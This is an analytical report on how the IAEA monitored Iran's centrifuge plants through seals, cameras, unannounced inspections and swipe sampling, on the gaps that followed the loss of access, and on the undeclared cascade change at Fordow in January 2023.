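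Under Annex I, Iran could take centrifuges out of storage only to replace failed or damaged ones, and the IAEA had to confirm each failure before Iran removed the old machine. Iran also had to declare its stock of rotor tubes and bellows, which are parts of the spinning rotor, and let the agency count them and monitor the machines that made them (EEAS).

An operator who wanted to rebuild a dismantled cascade would need centrifuges from the store or the workshops, and the IAEA monitored both. Between November 2020 and February 2021, Iran withdrew 97 IR-1 centrifuges from storage as replacements for the main plant at Natanz (IAEA). If 164 had left the store and only 97 had failed, inspectors would have had 67 centrifuges to look for. They would also have had to look for any missing headers or valves.

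The system was much weaker against a reconfiguration of machines already in place, which needs nothing from the store except perhaps some pipe. In January 2021, while the monitoring was still complete, Iran joined the six IR-1 cascades at Fordow into three interconnected pairs. The IAEA knew to look because Iran had announced that it would enrich to 20% there, and inspectors confirmed the new connections on 4 January. Cameras also could not stop Iran from openly breaking the JCPOA. The IAEA watched the monitored workshops make parts for cascades that the deal did not allow.

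### Pipes and valves in daily use

Seals work best on things that nobody needs to touch. Operators open and close valves to change cylinders or isolate a cascade for repair, so a seal on each of those valves would have to be removed and replaced every time. *Radiation-Triggered Surveillance for UF6 Monitoring* (Curtis, 2015) describes this problem at the stations where cylinders feed gas into a plant and collect it. If the station doors were sealed, an inspector would have to be on site all the time to avoid delaying the operator. The operator could attach and remove electronic seals instead, but Curtis thinks this works best in view of a camera. Even a permanent seal on a valve would not reveal a new pipe connected elsewhere.

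Intact seals on a machine are good evidence that it is not running, but they have to come off before it can be used. The IAEA had sealed machines for making centrifuge parts at a new workshop at Natanz. Iran then asked for cameras so that it could start production, and on 12 April 2022 the agency installed them and removed the seals (IAEA, 2022).

Cameras are harder to use in a cascade hall. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement treats the hall as commercially sensitive, and Curtis notes that the agency may not film there without permission. In an international project that ended in 1983, the countries with centrifuge technology debated monitoring the hall's boundary but decided that short-notice visits made this unnecessary.

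The agency can film the feed and withdrawal areas, and by March 2015 it was using both seals and cameras in that part of Natanz. But people work there all day, and motion triggers most IAEA cameras. A camera in a busy area can produce thousands of files a month for inspectors to review. The operator's equipment can also block the view, and inspectors usually can't control the lighting. Curtis proposes using radiation detectors to trigger the cameras, so that they record mainly the movement of UF6 cylinders. He found no sign that anyone had tried this at a centrifuge plant. It would help inspectors spot undeclared cylinders, but a fitter changing a pipe would not trigger the cameras.

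### From stored recordings to no recordings

On 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop the JCPOA's extra monitoring on 23 February, as a new Iranian law required. On 21 February, Iran and the agency agreed on a temporary arrangement, at first for up to three months. The JCPOA cameras and instruments would keep running, and the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors could use them to reconstruct the missing period. Until then, the agency could not view the recordings or read its electronic seals. It still had regular access to Natanz and Fordow, but no longer daily access on request.

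An apparent act of sabotage in June 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, led to a gap in the recordings from a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Israel National News reported that one of the four IAEA cameras there was destroyed, that its footage was missing and that Iran then removed all four. The agency could not install replacements until December, and it was unsure whether Iran had made parts in the meantime (IAEA).

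On 8 June 2022, Iran announced that inspectors would have to remove the cameras and instruments that its safeguards agreement did not require. Over the next three days, they removed 27 cameras, the OLEM at Natanz and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant, and stored them under seal. Grossi said that "forty-something" other cameras would stay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

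At the time, Grossi thought the damage might be repairable if the equipment went back within three to four weeks. By 7 September more than 12 weeks had passed, and the IAEA reported that it had no information on Iran's stock of rotors and their parts.

Without the JCPOA equipment, inspectors could still detect changes in piping at the cascades they visited in the declared plants. On 31 August 2022 they confirmed that the 30 original IR-1 cascades at the FEP were in the same configuration as in January 2016. On 6 September they saw Iran starting to interconnect two cascades at the pilot plant, a day after it had told them of the plan. But they could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether all of them were in places the agency knew about.

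### The strikes and the loss of access

Even those visits ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States joined. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. Nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September 2026, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. That month, inspectors spent four days at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the strikes had not damaged, in their only inspection of the quarter.

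In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. It still did not know exactly where the enrichment plant at Isfahan was, and Iran had not let it see the plant's design plans.

Reuters reported that diplomats believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets in 2025, although one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. In March 2026, Grossi had said that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the tunnels too. If both beliefs are right, that uranium, which needs the least further enrichment, is close to an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen.

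Iran blames the deadlock on President Trump's threats to attack its nuclear facilities again. It told the agency that the deadlock would continue "until the root causes of the present situation are addressed". It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked for assurances that what inspectors learn will stay confidential. According to the Associated Press, Iran says it is firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allow.

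At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy reported for Reuters that they replied that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from reaching the sites and that the inspectors have long been ready to return.

That deals with whether inspections are feasible, but not with Iran's fear that they could help an attacker. The fear is understandable, because Iran's sites have been bombed in two wars. Still, Iran's position would leave the agency with no date for a return and no way to check the uranium in the meantime. In its November report, the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggested "technical and gradual measures" that could lead to full inspections. This seems the most practical of the proposals, since the two sides wouldn't have to settle the wider conflict first.

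### Why a gap cannot be fully repaired

If inspectors returned tomorrow, they could count every centrifuge they found. To know whether any were missing, they would also need a reliable earlier count and a record of what Iran had made since. The arithmetic is simple:

stored now = stored before + made − installed − scrapped

In a hypothetical case, an operator declares 300 new centrifuges but has made 500 and installed the other 200 at an undeclared site.

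| Centrifuges | Operator's declaration | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| In storage at the last reliable count | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Made since then | 300 | 500 |
| Installed at declared plants | 200 | 200 |
| Scrapped | 100 | 100 |
| Installed elsewhere | 0 | 200 |
| In storage now | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An inspector would find 1,000 centrifuges in the store and 200 new ones in the declared plants, exactly as declared. The false declaration balances because the operator has left the same 200 machines out of two of its lines. Workshop footage could expose the omission, but only if cameras were recording when the machines were made.

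The IAEA likewise said in September 2022 that, to close the gap, it would need extra inspection powers, Iran's complete records and proof that the stored recordings were complete and accurate. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges" in reconciling Iran's declared stock of centrifuges with the situation before February 2021.

Dating a change is difficult for the same reason. If inspectors find a pipe connection that does not match the declared design, they know only that someone made it after the last reliable check. An electronic seal might narrow the possible period to minutes, and monthly visits to a month. At Natanz and Fordow, that period had reached 17 months by November 2026. Bomb damage and repairs could also have removed much of the piping inspectors would want to compare with the old drawings.

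The agency does have a baseline for highly enriched uranium, its pre-strike estimate that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%. If inspectors later found only 395 kg, the missing 45 kg would contain about 27 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the amount they aim to detect within a month. Iran could say the missing uranium was under the rubble, and without seals or camera images from the past 17 months, the agency might be unable to show otherwise.

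## Unannounced inspections and swipe samples

Seals and cameras do little to protect the piping inside a cascade hall, so the IAEA sends inspectors to see how the pipes are laid out on the day of the visit. Governments disagreed for more than a decade about whether to let inspectors in. In 1983 the countries with centrifuge technology agreed to a small number of unannounced visits, and inspectors later made such visits to Natanz and Fordow too. They also wipe dust from surfaces in the plants, which can hold traces of gas from months earlier.

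### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Operators wanted inspectors to stay outside the centrifuge hall to protect its secrets. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews, a former IAEA official recalls the Dutch plant at Almelo refusing to let inspectors in. He says that inspectors outside could not give assurance that the operator wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

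In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981), Gordon, Stewart and colleagues studied inspection strategies for a plant that the United States was planning at Portsmouth, Ohio. They concluded that frequent access to the cascade floor would give inspectors most of the information they needed, but could also expose the most technology. To keep inspectors at a distance, they considered placing detectors on the roof, behind ports in the walls and on the overhead cranes, as well as having plant staff carry sealed instruments around the hall while the inspector waited outside. From 290 combinations, they selected 10 strategies for further study. They rejected a plan for staff to carry a video camera, because the staff could mislead the inspector about where it was.

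Radiation detectors could help find highly enriched uranium or undeclared stocks. But the only measure the team listed for checking whether the plant matched its declared design was looking at the equipment.

Governments could also have closed the hall to inspectors and monitored everything that crossed its boundary. In a 1985 guide to its inspections, the IAEA called such a system complex, costly and intrusive.

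In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to agree on a common approach to safeguards. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. Walker (2017) reconstructs the talks from government documents in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were partners in enrichment, but they failed to agree on a joint position for much of the first year. By late 1981, the British and West German governments feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo. Walker accepts that the partnership may have slowed progress there, but thinks the Dutch would have achieved less without their partners.

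After two and a half years, the project chose "limited-frequency unannounced access". *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) presents this as the best solution for commercial plants in Non-Proliferation Treaty countries. Limiting the number of visits restricted what inspectors could learn about the machines, and giving no notice made it harder for an operator to hide a change beforehand. According to the conference paper *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards*, the project reached its conclusion on 4 February 1983 and wanted the same approach for every country with the technology.

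### What inspectors compare in the hall

A plant typically receives 4 to 14 unannounced visits a year, according to Durst and colleagues. The agency tells the national authorities that its inspectors are coming and usually asks for access to the hall within two hours. The visits take little inspector time. In the IAEA's 1985 example of a year's work at an enrichment plant, 12 unannounced visits took 12 of the 116 person-days, and inspectors spent the rest checking the uranium itself.

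Inside the hall, inspectors compare the cascades with design drawings and reference photographs. They look for new connections between cascades, undeclared feed or withdrawal equipment, and new pipes through the walls. If a header ends in a blank plate in the photograph but now has a pipe bolted to it, the operator has to explain why. Inspectors may also hold a radiation detector against a header to test for highly enriched uranium, put seals on valves that normally stay open or closed, and take swipes. The agency's criteria also provide for gas samples from the hall, but Durst and colleagues write that operators seldom allow them.

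These checks require a clear view of the pipes, but the IAEA does not need to know how the rotors and bearings hidden inside the centrifuge casings work. Durst and colleagues advise designers to run the headers overhead in plain sight or under removable floor covers, to label and color-code them, and to avoid hidden spaces next to the hall. At some newer plants, inspectors have also used a laser scanner that records the equipment in fine detail, which should help them find small differences that a person with a photo album could miss.

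Even a careful comparison can miss a reconfiguration. An operator may be able to reroute gas through existing valves and pipes. It may also undo a change before inspectors arrive, which the IAEA's 1985 guide lists as a way to conceal production of highly enriched uranium.

The 1983 approach also left another gap. Without changing the piping, an operator could feed undeclared natural uranium through cascades that were otherwise running as declared, then remove the product. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) explains that the IAEA later addressed this by having operators submit declarations to an electronic "mailbox", which inspectors compare with the cylinders they find during random inspections.

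### Access to Natanz and Fordow

The IAEA for many years used the Hexapartite approach as its basic model for inspecting centrifuge plants. Boyer and colleagues name Iran, China and Brazil as exceptions.

Diplomacy widened inspectors' access in Iran in two steps. In the first, an interim deal of November 2013, Iran agreed to let them into Natanz and Fordow every day to collect camera records. The Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* shows that this access applied on days when inspectors were not already there for other work, including unannounced inspections. Inspectors could therefore already make unannounced inspections before the JCPOA.

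The JCPOA then gave the IAEA 15 years of daily access on request to Fordow and the relevant buildings at Natanz. At Natanz, this let inspectors check that the cascades were still in the configuration the deal had fixed. At Fordow, any UF6 in a cascade would have been a breach, so inspectors didn't have to work out whether the cascade was making 5% or 20% material.

Iran ended this arrangement in February 2021. Its letter to the agency, quoted in a report to the agency's board (IAEA, 2021), listed eight kinds of measure that would stop. They included access under the JCPOA, the long-term presence of inspectors and the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared nuclear plants. Iran promised to keep implementing its Safeguards Agreement "fully and without limitation", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *The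 IAEA's Latest Iran NPT Safeguards Report*.

This loss mattered less for detecting a piping change at a known plant than the length of the list suggests. Under the Safeguards Agreement, inspectors could still make some of their visits without notice, and they found the changed connections at Fordow during an unannounced inspection in January 2023. At the declared plants, they lost the right to return day after day whenever they wanted.

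Even ordinary inspections stopped after the June 2025 strikes. In October 2026, Grossi urged Iran at the UN Security Council to grant access immediately, calling this Iran's "legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

### How often inspectors need to come

Suppose that inspectors visit a plant at random, once every 5 days on average, and that the operator makes a change and leaves it in place for 10 days. On average, two visits will fall within the 10 days, but by chance there may be four or none. If the timing of each visit is independent of the others, the probability of no visit is e^(−2), or about 14%. The probability that inspectors see the change is therefore 1 − e^(−2), about 86%, assuming that every visit would notice it. In general,

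P = 1 − e^(−L/G)

where L is the number of days the change lasts and G is the average number of days between visits. The following table gives the probability for several combinations.

| Average time between random visits | Change lasts 2 days | Change lasts 10 days | Change lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 days | 33% | 86% | over 99% |
| 1 month (12 visits a year) | 6% | 28% | 63% |
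| 3 months (4 visits a year) | 2% | 10% | 28% |

The two bottom rows are close to the range that the Hexapartite approach produced. In those rows, inspectors have a fair chance of finding a change that lasts a month or more, but a poor chance of finding one that lasts a few days. The top row shows the benefit of daily access, at least if the agency used it every day or so.

If inspectors come on a fixed timetable, exactly every 5 days, they are certain to see any change that lasts for 10. They take 2.5 days on average to find a change that starts at an arbitrary moment, compared with 5 days for random visits. A fixed timetable is therefore better for catching changes made by mistake or by an operator who ignores the timetable.

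An operator that wants to hide a change can make it just after a scheduled visit. Nobody can then notice it for 5 days, and nobody will ever see it if the operator restores the pipes before the next visit. Random visits remove this safe period. Under random visits, a change that lasts 4 days has a 55% chance of being discovered, whenever the operator starts.

In practice, visits are seldom completely random. Durst and colleagues note that some countries do not allow unannounced access in the evening, at weekends or on holidays. An operator in such a country knows on Friday evening that it has about 60 hours before any inspector will enter the hall on Monday morning. The formula does not apply to a change that fits into that time, because no number of weekday visits can detect it.

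Assuming that inspectors would notice the change on every visit is also generous. If an inspector has only an even chance of spotting a new pipe, the effect is the same as halving the number of visits, and the 86% in the first example falls to 63%. Better photographs, clear labels and laser scans can therefore improve detection as much as extra inspections.

The IAEA's 1985 guide bases the frequency of visits on how long it is estimated an operator would need to rearrange the cascades or change how they run, and then to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, conclude that unannounced inspections work for detecting this production only if the operator needs about 20 to 30 days. With 12 random visits a year, the chance of seeing a change is 48% if it lasts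 20 days and 63% if it lasts 30. The paper takes 50% as the normal detection target when inspectors sample material in a country with an ordinary safeguards agreement.

Boyer and colleagues expect such long periods only at small plants. At large plants, they would rely on unattended instruments that measure all the uranium passing through, with 4 to 7 unannounced visits a year to service the instruments and check them for tampering.

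The plants at Natanz and Fordow were small by commercial standards, but Iran could save time there by starting with enriched uranium. Boyer and colleagues estimate that enriching uranium from 5% to 90% takes about a quarter of the work of reaching 90% from natural uranium, so inspectors needed to come more often.

### What one particle can reveal

An operator can put pipes back in a few days, but removing every trace of the gas that went through them is much harder. Small amounts of UF6 escape when staff connect a cylinder or open a pipe. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form tiny solid particles, which settle on floors, valves and other surfaces. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with clean cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them to a laboratory.

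Analysts use a mass spectrometer to measure the uranium isotopes in a swipe sample. The instrument turns the uranium into charged atoms and sorts them by mass. Paudel, Springfels and Wood (2022), in *Assessing High Fidelity Multi-Component Models to Facilitate Safeguards*, mention two versions of the technique. One heats the sample on a metal filament, and the other uses a very hot plasma.

Because the laboratory can measure particles one at a time, it can find a single particle that is more enriched than the rest. If a swipe held 1,000 particles at 60% enrichment and one of equal size at 80%, analysts who dissolved the whole sample and measured the mixture would get 60.02%, which nobody could tell apart from 60%.

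Each uranium particle preserves the enrichment level of the gas it came from. If the level in a pipe rises for a few minutes and some gas escapes while it is raised, swipe samples can still reveal the rise weeks later. An online monitor may miss it by averaging readings over time, and inspectors visiting the next morning would find the plant running normally. The best-known example is from Fordow, where inspectors in January 2023 found particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the declared level.

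Swipe sampling by the IAEA is a strong deterrent. Boyer and colleagues write that if it were completely effective and timely, it would deter an operator from using a reactor-fuel enrichment plant to make highly enriched uranium. It is not completely effective, because gas may not escape while the plant is enriching to a higher level, and inspectors may wipe a surface the particles did not reach. A swipe without unusual particles therefore does not prove that the enrichment level never rose.

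Swipe results do not always arrive in time. Like gas samples, swipes must go to a laboratory, where analysts first have to find the few uranium particles among ordinary dust. Meanwhile, the operator can restore the plant's original configuration or prepare an explanation.

### Quantity, date and cause

A particle one micrometer across weighs a few trillionths of a gram. It would look the same whether the cascade it came from exceeded its declared level for a minute or for months. To find out how much uranium the operator made, inspectors need other evidence, such as the contents of the product cylinders, the readings of an online monitor or the uranium-235 balance of the whole plant.

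The isotopes also do not show when the particle landed. Inspectors can narrow this down by comparing the swipe with earlier ones from the same place. If those had no particles at that enrichment level, the new particle probably landed after they were taken, although the earlier swipes might have missed it.

Paudel and colleagues write that swipe samples are highly effective at detecting enrichment other than the declared level but cannot explain it. The design of the cascade may produce a range of enrichment levels in normal use. A centrifuge may fail and disturb the flow of gas. A cascade can also overshoot during startup, briefly enriching the gas more than the operator intended. Or the operator may be misusing the plant. Reconfiguration is only one form of misuse, and their companion paper, *Using Multi-Component Models to Assess Safeguards Measures* (2022), mentions undeclared feed as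 another.

### Can the minor isotopes show how a cascade ran?

Paudel and Springfels, of PNNL, and Wood, of the University of Virginia, investigated whether examining the isotopes more closely could help. Besides the two main isotopes, natural uranium contains uranium-234, which makes up about one atom in 18,000. Uranium that has been through a reactor also contains uranium-236. Centrifuges concentrate uranium-234, the lightest of these isotopes, slightly more strongly than uranium-235.

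Boyer and colleagues point out that uranium-234 enrichment generally follows uranium-235 enrichment. Any extra information from measuring uranium-234 must therefore come from small departures from this pattern, which depend on how the gas moved through the cascade.

The team tested this with computer models. It first modeled a single centrifuge with a new two-dimensional model of how several isotopes separate inside the machine, and compared the results with those of an older model that averages across the rotor's radius. It then used the machine data in a model of a whole cascade, which calculates the gas flow and the share of each isotope.

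The simulated plant enriched natural uranium to 19.75%, just below the limit for highly enriched uranium. Paudel and colleagues compared doing this in a single cascade with doing it in two steps, first to 5% and then to 19.75%. They also simulated deliberate and accidental departures from normal operation. The companion paper, *Using Multi-Component Models to Assess Safeguards Measures*, makes a similar comparison for cascades producing low-enriched uranium at different levels, using a different model centrifuge. It compares a deliberate violation by the operator with the accidental failure of a machine, and considers whether plants that enrich to between 5% and 19.75% need different safeguards from those that make ordinary reactor fuel.

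An enrichment monitor on the product pipe would read 19.75% whether the uranium was enriched in one step or two. If the two routes left clearly different amounts of uranium-234 in the product, inspectors could use a swipe sample to learn about the connections between the cascades as well as the enrichment level. The team's approach is to calculate upper and lower bounds for normal and abnormal operation and compare swipe results with them. A particle that fitted only one explanation would be strong evidence for it, but a result where the ranges overlap would not help inspectors distinguish between them.

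In practice, inspectors would need to know how closely the generic centrifuges in the models resemble the machines in the plant, and operators protect that kind of information. Inspectors would also need to know the feed, because the share of uranium-234 varies slightly between ores and can be quite different in uranium from a reactor. An analyst who assumed the wrong feed might attribute its isotopes to a change in the cascade. The amounts of uranium-234 are also minute. A one-micrometer particle of natural uranium contains several billion uranium atoms but only a few hundred thousand of uranium-234, and the laboratory will detect only some of them.

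The method could at best identify a physical event, such as a failed machine or a second enrichment step, but it could not establish whether the operator intended it. A cascade that overshot during startup would leave the same particles whether the operator let it happen deliberately or by mistake.

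## The undeclared change at Fordow in January 2023

In January 2023, Iran changed the connections between two cascades at Fordow without first telling the IAEA, and inspectors discovered the change within days. The uranium entering and leaving the cascades stayed at the enrichment levels Iran had declared. The agency and Iran were still discussing a few dust particles from the plant two months later.

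### What Iran had declared

The two cascades each had 166 IR-6 centrifuges, and one had modified sub-headers. Murphy (2022), in *Iran Prepares Enrichment Escalation at Fordow Plant, IAEA Report Shows*, reported for Reuters that it was the first cascade of this kind and could easily switch between enrichment levels. Iran was preparing to use it in June 2022 but had not told the IAEA which level it would produce. Inspectors knew about the sub-headers, and Iran's Safeguards Agreement allowed it to install them. But because the sub-headers made it easier to change enrichment levels, inspectors would have less time to catch a change in progress.

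Iran at first ran the two cascades separately. In November 2022, it updated its design information questionnaire (DIQ) to add the interconnected mode for making uranium enriched to 60%, and kept the older modes. After that, inspectors learned very little from seeing that the cascades were joined, because Iran had declared that they could be. They also had to check how the cascades were joined.

By 1 February 2023 the agency had stepped up its inspections of Fordow, as it had announced in November, but it was still discussing with Iran some of the measures it wanted.

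### From the change to the agency's last letter

The dates below come from the IAEA reports of 1 February, 28 February and 31 May 2023.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Inspectors make an unannounced visit. Later that day, by Iran's account, the operator changes the connections. |
| 21 January | On another unannounced visit, inspectors find the cascades joined in a way "substantially different" from the DIQ. |
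| 22 January | During a monthly check, inspectors take swipe samples at the point where the operator samples the product. |
| 23 January | The IAEA writes to Iran that its failure to declare the change is inconsistent with Article 45, and asks for an updated DIQ. |
| 25 January | Iran provides the DIQ, and inspectors check the plant against it. |
| 1 February | Director General Rafael Grossi reports the change to the agency's board and the UN Security Council. |
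| 20 February | Iran offers an explanation for highly enriched particles in the swipe samples. |
| 26 February | Inspectors take samples from the product cylinder. |
| 28 February | Grossi reports the particles. |
| 30 March | The IAEA tells Iran that it has no further questions about the particles for now. |

The IAEA's reports are inconsistent about when Iran supplied the updated DIQ. Those of 28 February and 31 May give the date as 25 February, but the report of 1 February already mentions it. Iran may have supplied two updates, since the 25 February update also covered eight new cascades planned for the plant's other wing. The May report placed the discovery at "FEP", the main plant at Natanz, and the IAEA corrected this to "FFEP" a week later.

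The five-day figure depends on Iran's statement that it made the change on 16 January. The unannounced visit that day partly supports this, since inspectors would presumably have noticed an earlier change, but the agency has not published what the inspectors checked.

The IAEA has not published which pipes or valves Iran altered, or what caught the inspectors' attention. Footnotes to the February report show that the change moved the output of 60% product from the cascade without the modified sub-headers, as Iran had declared in November, to the cascade that had them.

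### What each kind of evidence could do

To discover the change, the inspectors needed both a view of the plant and a recent declaration detailed enough to compare with it. The IAEA's reports credit the discovery to the unannounced inspection alone, but the inspectors would have had nothing to object to if the November DIQ had said only that the two cascades might work together.

With the feed and product still at their declared levels, an enrichment monitor would have been much less useful. Weighing the product would not have proved a change either. On 13 February, inspectors verified that the plant had made 19.2 kg of UF6 enriched to up to 60% since 21 November. That total covers eight weeks before the change and four weeks after it. A large difference in output between the two periods might have prompted questions, but output also changes when a centrifuge fails or the operator stops for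 maintenance.

The swipe samples contained unexpected highly enriched particles, but these did not reveal the new connections because they could equally have come from the old arrangement of pipes. The laboratory results also came later. Iran answered the agency's questions about the results on 20 February, four weeks after inspectors had found the change by looking at the plant.

Inspectors would have been in the plant on 22 January anyway for the monthly check, so the unannounced visit the day before may have brought the discovery forward by only a day. Surprise visits could matter more when an operator wants to hide new connections, because the operator could restore the old ones before a regular check. Nothing in the agency's reports suggests that Iran tried this. By 28 February it had declared the change and was still running the cascades in the new way. The case therefore shows that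 inspectors can find a change that the operator leaves in place, which is easier than finding one that lasts only a weekend.

### Iran's reply

Iran denied that there had been an undeclared change. On the day of Grossi's report, Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, said that an inspector had made an error and "realised his mistake" after hearing Iran's explanation, according to AFP's *Iran says UN watchdog inspector made centrifuge report error* (2023). The organization's head, Mohammad Eslami, repeated this the next day.

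Iran's mission in Vienna gave a fuller answer in a note of 6 February, published in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 6 février 2023 reçue de la mission permanente* (2023). It argued that Iran had announced enrichment to 60% in a letter of 17 November and that the DIQ already fully described the connections between the two cascades, under "mode 4". It said the cascades could run separately or together, and that Iran had introduced no new mode that would require notice under Article 45. According to the mission, inspectors contacted Vienna during the visit of 25 January and then told the operator that they had verified the process. The mission also accused the agency of leaking confidential information and turning a routine technical question into a political one.

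The agency says that on 25 January Iran supplied an updated DIQ reflecting the new way of operating, but Iran's note says that the DIQ had not changed. Outsiders cannot check which account is right, because the DIQ is confidential.

The agency's account is nevertheless more convincing. Its inspectors had seen the cascades running in the declared interconnected mode on 22 November, so they knew what that arrangement looked like. Its reports also say that the final product now came from the other cascade, a physical difference that Iran's note does not address. The note shows only that Iran had declared a pair of interconnected cascades producing uranium enriched to 60%, which the agency never disputed.

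The agency changed its wording after receiving the note. On 1 February it wrote that the connections differed from the declared "mode of operation". On 28 February it wrote that they differed from the declared "design information" and called the new arrangement a "way of operating". It gave no reason for the change, but the later wording is accurate whether or not the new arrangement counts as a separate mode. Article 45 covers any modification relevant to safeguards, whatever the operator calls it.

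The United States, Britain, France and Germany sided with the agency. World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations* quotes their argument that missing notifications undermine "timely detection" at Iran's plants. According to Al Jazeera's *Iran and the West clash over IAEA report on Fordow nuclear plant*, they added that they would judge Iran by the agency's reports, not by Iran's "purported intent".

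### The particles at 83.7%

The swipe samples of 22 January contained particles of uranium enriched to as much as 83.7%, although Iran had declared no more than 60%. The agency told Iran that the particles were inconsistent with its declaration and asked where they had come from.

Iran replied in its letter of 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" in the enrichment level might have occurred when it began making the 60% product in November 2022, or while it was replacing the feed cylinder. Kamalvandi called the particles a momentary side effect of trying to reach 60%, according to the Associated Press article *UN report says uranium particles enriched up to 83.7 percent found* (Liechtenstein, 2023).

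Neither of the occasions Iran gave in its letter was the change of 16 January. Blaming that change would have been hard to reconcile with Iran's position that it had introduced nothing new. Inspectors found the particles after the change, but the IAEA has not published earlier swipe results from Fordow that would show whether they were already there in December. It is therefore unclear whether the particles were related to the new connections.

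On 26 February, inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November, and laboratory analysis showed that the uranium in it was enriched to no more than 60%. This is good evidence that Iran had not collected a large quantity at 83.7% in that cylinder, but it does not rule out a short episode. At the average rate of production, the cylinder would have held about 22 kg of UF6. If 0.2 kg of that, about a day's output, had been at 83.7% and the rest at 60%, the average would have been 60.2%. If the rest had been slightly below 60%, the average would not have exceeded 60%.

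Some outside analysts rejected Iran's explanation at once. FDD, a think tank that was calling for tougher sanctions, published Andrea Stricker's brief *Iran Enriched Uranium to Near Atomic-Weapons Grade, IAEA Confirms* (2023), which said that Iran had probably been experimenting with higher enrichment and "was caught red-handed". Liechtenstein reported that experts thought such a large departure from the intended enrichment level would make inspectors suspicious.

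Between 22 February and 19 March, Iran gave the agency more information and operating data at several meetings, and the agency compared these with its own measurements. In its letter of 30 March, the agency concluded that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It also found no sign that Iran had accumulated or collected uranium enriched above 60% at Fordow.

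"Not inconsistent" means that the agency found nothing to contradict what Iran said, which is weaker than confirming that it was correct. The IAEA had used the same phrase in September 2010, after swipes from the main plant at Natanz showed a few particles enriched to as much as 7.1%, above the declared limit of 5%. In May 2023, the agency also still had to evaluate its annual stocktaking at Fordow, which inspectors had just carried out, before it could confirm that no nuclear material had been diverted from the plant.

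Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2023) read the result in much the same way in *The IAEA’s Iran NPT Safeguards Report*. They thought the high enrichment level had apparently occurred only once, but that the agency's finding did not resolve whether Iran had produced it on purpose. This judgment is more cautious than Stricker's in February and better supported, because the published evidence does not establish what the operator intended.

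### Changes that Iran declared

Iran had reported other changes to the agency beforehand, but the amount of notice varied widely. In 2010, it gave poor notice of one change at the Natanz pilot plant and good notice of another.

On 8 February 2010, Iran told the IAEA that it would move low-enriched uranium to the pilot plant the next day to begin enriching it to 20%. The agency asked Iran not to feed any into the process until the agency had adjusted its safeguards. When inspectors arrived on 10 February, the operator told them that feeding had begun the previous evening to condition the equipment (passivation), according to the IAEA report of that day.

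A month later, on 10 March, Iran announced that it would add a second cascade of 164 IR-1 centrifuges and connect it to the first, in order to leave less uranium-235 in the waste. The agency answered within two days that the change required a full revision of its inspection plan, and asked Iran not to feed the second cascade until they had agreed on a revised plan.

Iran accepted a revised plan on 12 May. According to the IAEA report of 31 May 2010, it provided for:

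- a monthly check of the uranium in the plant, a monthly design information verification (DIV) and two unannounced inspections a month
- seals on every possible exit route for UF6, and on pipes between the production area and the area for testing new centrifuges
- better camera coverage of the cascades and of the feed and withdrawal area
- data from the operator's scales, and gas samples that included some from the cascades themselves.

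The cameras and gas sampling among the cascades went beyond what commercial operators usually accept. The agency installed the seals and cameras in late April, before the formal agreement. On 30 June, Iran asked the agency to rearrange the seals so that the two cascades could work together. Inspectors did this on 3 July, and Iran began feeding the second cascade on 13 July, 125 days after announcing its plan.

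The agency's reports do not explain why Iran waited. The second cascade had been ready for testing since early April, so construction alone does not explain the delay. Iran needed the agency to move its seals before the cascades could run as planned. Breaking the seals would have left evidence for the next inspector, whereas nothing in the published account of the January 2023 change suggests that Iran had to disturb a seal.

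The agency had fewer tools when Iran began enriching to 60% at the same pilot plant on 17 April 2021, less than two months after Iran had stopped the JCPOA's extra monitoring. Inspectors could still follow what happened. In February 2023 they recorded two interconnected cascades there, one of IR-4 and one of IR-6 centrifuges, making the 60% product as the agency had previously described. They also saw the operator replacing centrifuges in a neighboring cascade. By then they had verified the production of 116.7 kg of UF6 enriched to up to 60%. In its February report, the agency did not complain about undeclared connections at the pilot plant.

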